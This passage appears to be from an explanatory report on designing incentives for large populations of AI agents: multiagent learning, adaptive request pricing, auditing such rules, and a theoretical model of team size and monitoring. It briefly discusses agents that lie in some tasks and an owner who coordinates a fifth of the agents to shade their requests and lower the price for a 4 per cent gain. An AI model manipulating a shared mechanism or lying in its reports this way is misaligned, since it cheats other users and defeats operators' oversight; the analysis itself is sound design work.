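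Kash, Friedman and Halpern make this point more generally in *Multiagent Learning in Large Anonymous Games* (2009). An agent may gain by steering what the others learn when there are only a few of them, but when there are many, it usually does better by learning the best response to them. Having many agents can also make learning easier, because individual errors average out.

Kash and colleagues tested this with agents that chose how much effort to put into a joint project, where effort brought a higher payoff if the others' average effort was high. Each agent kept one choice for a while, occasionally tried others, and then switched to whichever had given the best payoff. Two agents behaved chaotically. Ten learned the game but often made mistakes. A hundred converged quickly with few mistakes, and results were similar for populations of up to 5,000. When each agent's payoff depended on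 one randomly chosen partner instead of the average, learning took about ten times as long, so they recommend giving agents statistics about the whole population.

The operator may not need data from every user either. *Resource allocation in communication networks with large number of users* (2019) found in computer experiments that the reactions of relatively few users were enough to set prices accurately, at least in networks with few links.

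These results seem to conflict with those of Sanders and colleagues, who found that more players meant more instability, but the two studies used different games. Sanders and colleagues used random payoffs that depended on exactly who did what. Kash and colleagues assume that only the number of agents choosing each action matters, and that behaviour settles if everyone repeatedly switches to the best response to what the others just did. Many designed systems meet these conditions, and operators can often choose rules that meet them. But the second condition can easily fail, as it did in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, where 16 agents all rushed from one server to the other.

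The benefit of large numbers also depends on the agents being independent, because errors they share don't average out. And one owner may control many agents. If an owner of 2,000 of the 10,000 agents has each of them ask for one fewer request, the price settles at 4.8. Assuming the demand curve reflects what requests are worth, the owner gains about 4 per cent after subtracting the value of the missing requests. Han and colleagues' safety margins allow for an agent that lies in a small share of tasks, and Kash and colleagues expect a few disruptive agents to do little harm, but neither result covers an owner who controls a fifth of the agents.

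### Auditing a rule that keeps changing

Adaptive rules are harder to audit than fixed ones. If the limit was 100 requests and an agent sent 120, an auditor can easily confirm that the refusal was correct. But a price that changes every minute has more than half a million values a year, and to check whether one of them was fair, an auditor has to reconstruct the data behind it. An adaptive rule can also adjust to a slow, harmful change and fail to flag it, as an anomaly detector with a moving baseline can.

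A complete log solves part of this problem. A short formula sets the price in the example, so an auditor with a record of total demand can recalculate every value. The planners in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* and *The Good Shepherd* are small neural networks. An auditor can reproduce their decisions too, but it is harder to explain why a particular agent had to pay a particular fine.

Changing the rule less often also helps. Han and colleagues' rule keeps its payments fixed during each period, and later periods are longer. Their simulation of a million tasks had only five periods, so an auditor could examine each version before it took effect. This schedule also works well with delayed reports, because the rule needs new data only at the start of a period. It is closer to how regulators recalibrated trading halts, who published a proposal for each change. However, the rule will be out of date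 if the number of agents grows suddenly within a period.

An operator can also set fixed bounds, such as a maximum price and a shared cap on total requests, and let the rule adapt only within them. The auditor can check the bounds without understanding every adjustment. The bounds still need calibrating, but they limit the damage that a mistake in the adaptive part can do.

### When to change the number of agents instead

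Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, considers an operator who can choose both the agents' incentives and the size of the team. The operator sees only the team's total output, with some measurement error, and pays each agent a bonus for every unit. Agents dislike unpredictable pay. For an AI agent, this could mean that a run of low payments would exhaust its computing budget. If q is the value of a unit of output, the best bonus for a team of n agents is

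q / [1 + rcσ²G(n)],

where r measures the dislike of risk, c the cost of effort and σ² the basic measurement error. G(n) describes how the error grows with the team, and Ray assumes that it grows faster than n.

Suppose q and c are 1, rcσ² is 0.01 and G(n) is n². The model then gives:

| Agents | Best bonus per unit | Total value after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
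| 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

A team of 100 is worth less than a team of five because its output is so hard to measure that the operator can offer almost no bonus. If σ² quadruples, the operator does best to cut the team from ten to five and keep the bonus at 0.50, which gives a value of 1.25. Keeping the team at ten and reducing the bonus gives 1.0. Ray proves that when the operator can adjust the team size in response to σ², the best bonus stays exactly the same if G(n) is proportional to n raised to a power greater than 1, and that in other cases it changes less than it would with a fixed team.

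The model is purely theoretical. It assumes identical agents that respond to pay, and its result depends on the assumption about measurement error. Correlated errors are one reason to accept that assumption. If the errors in measuring any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the variance formula used earlier gives G(n) = n + ρn(n − 1), which grows faster than n. The best team size is then 1/√(ρrcσ²), or 100 agents if ρ and rcσ² are both 0.01. If the errors are uncorrelated, the model sets no upper limit on team size.

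Ray also considers a supervisor, possibly another AI agent, that reduces the measurement error at a cost. Better supervisors make larger teams worthwhile. If G(n) is n², a supervisor that does the same monitoring for half the cost doubles the best team size. But the supervisor also responds to incentives, so the operator has to pay it enough to monitor carefully.
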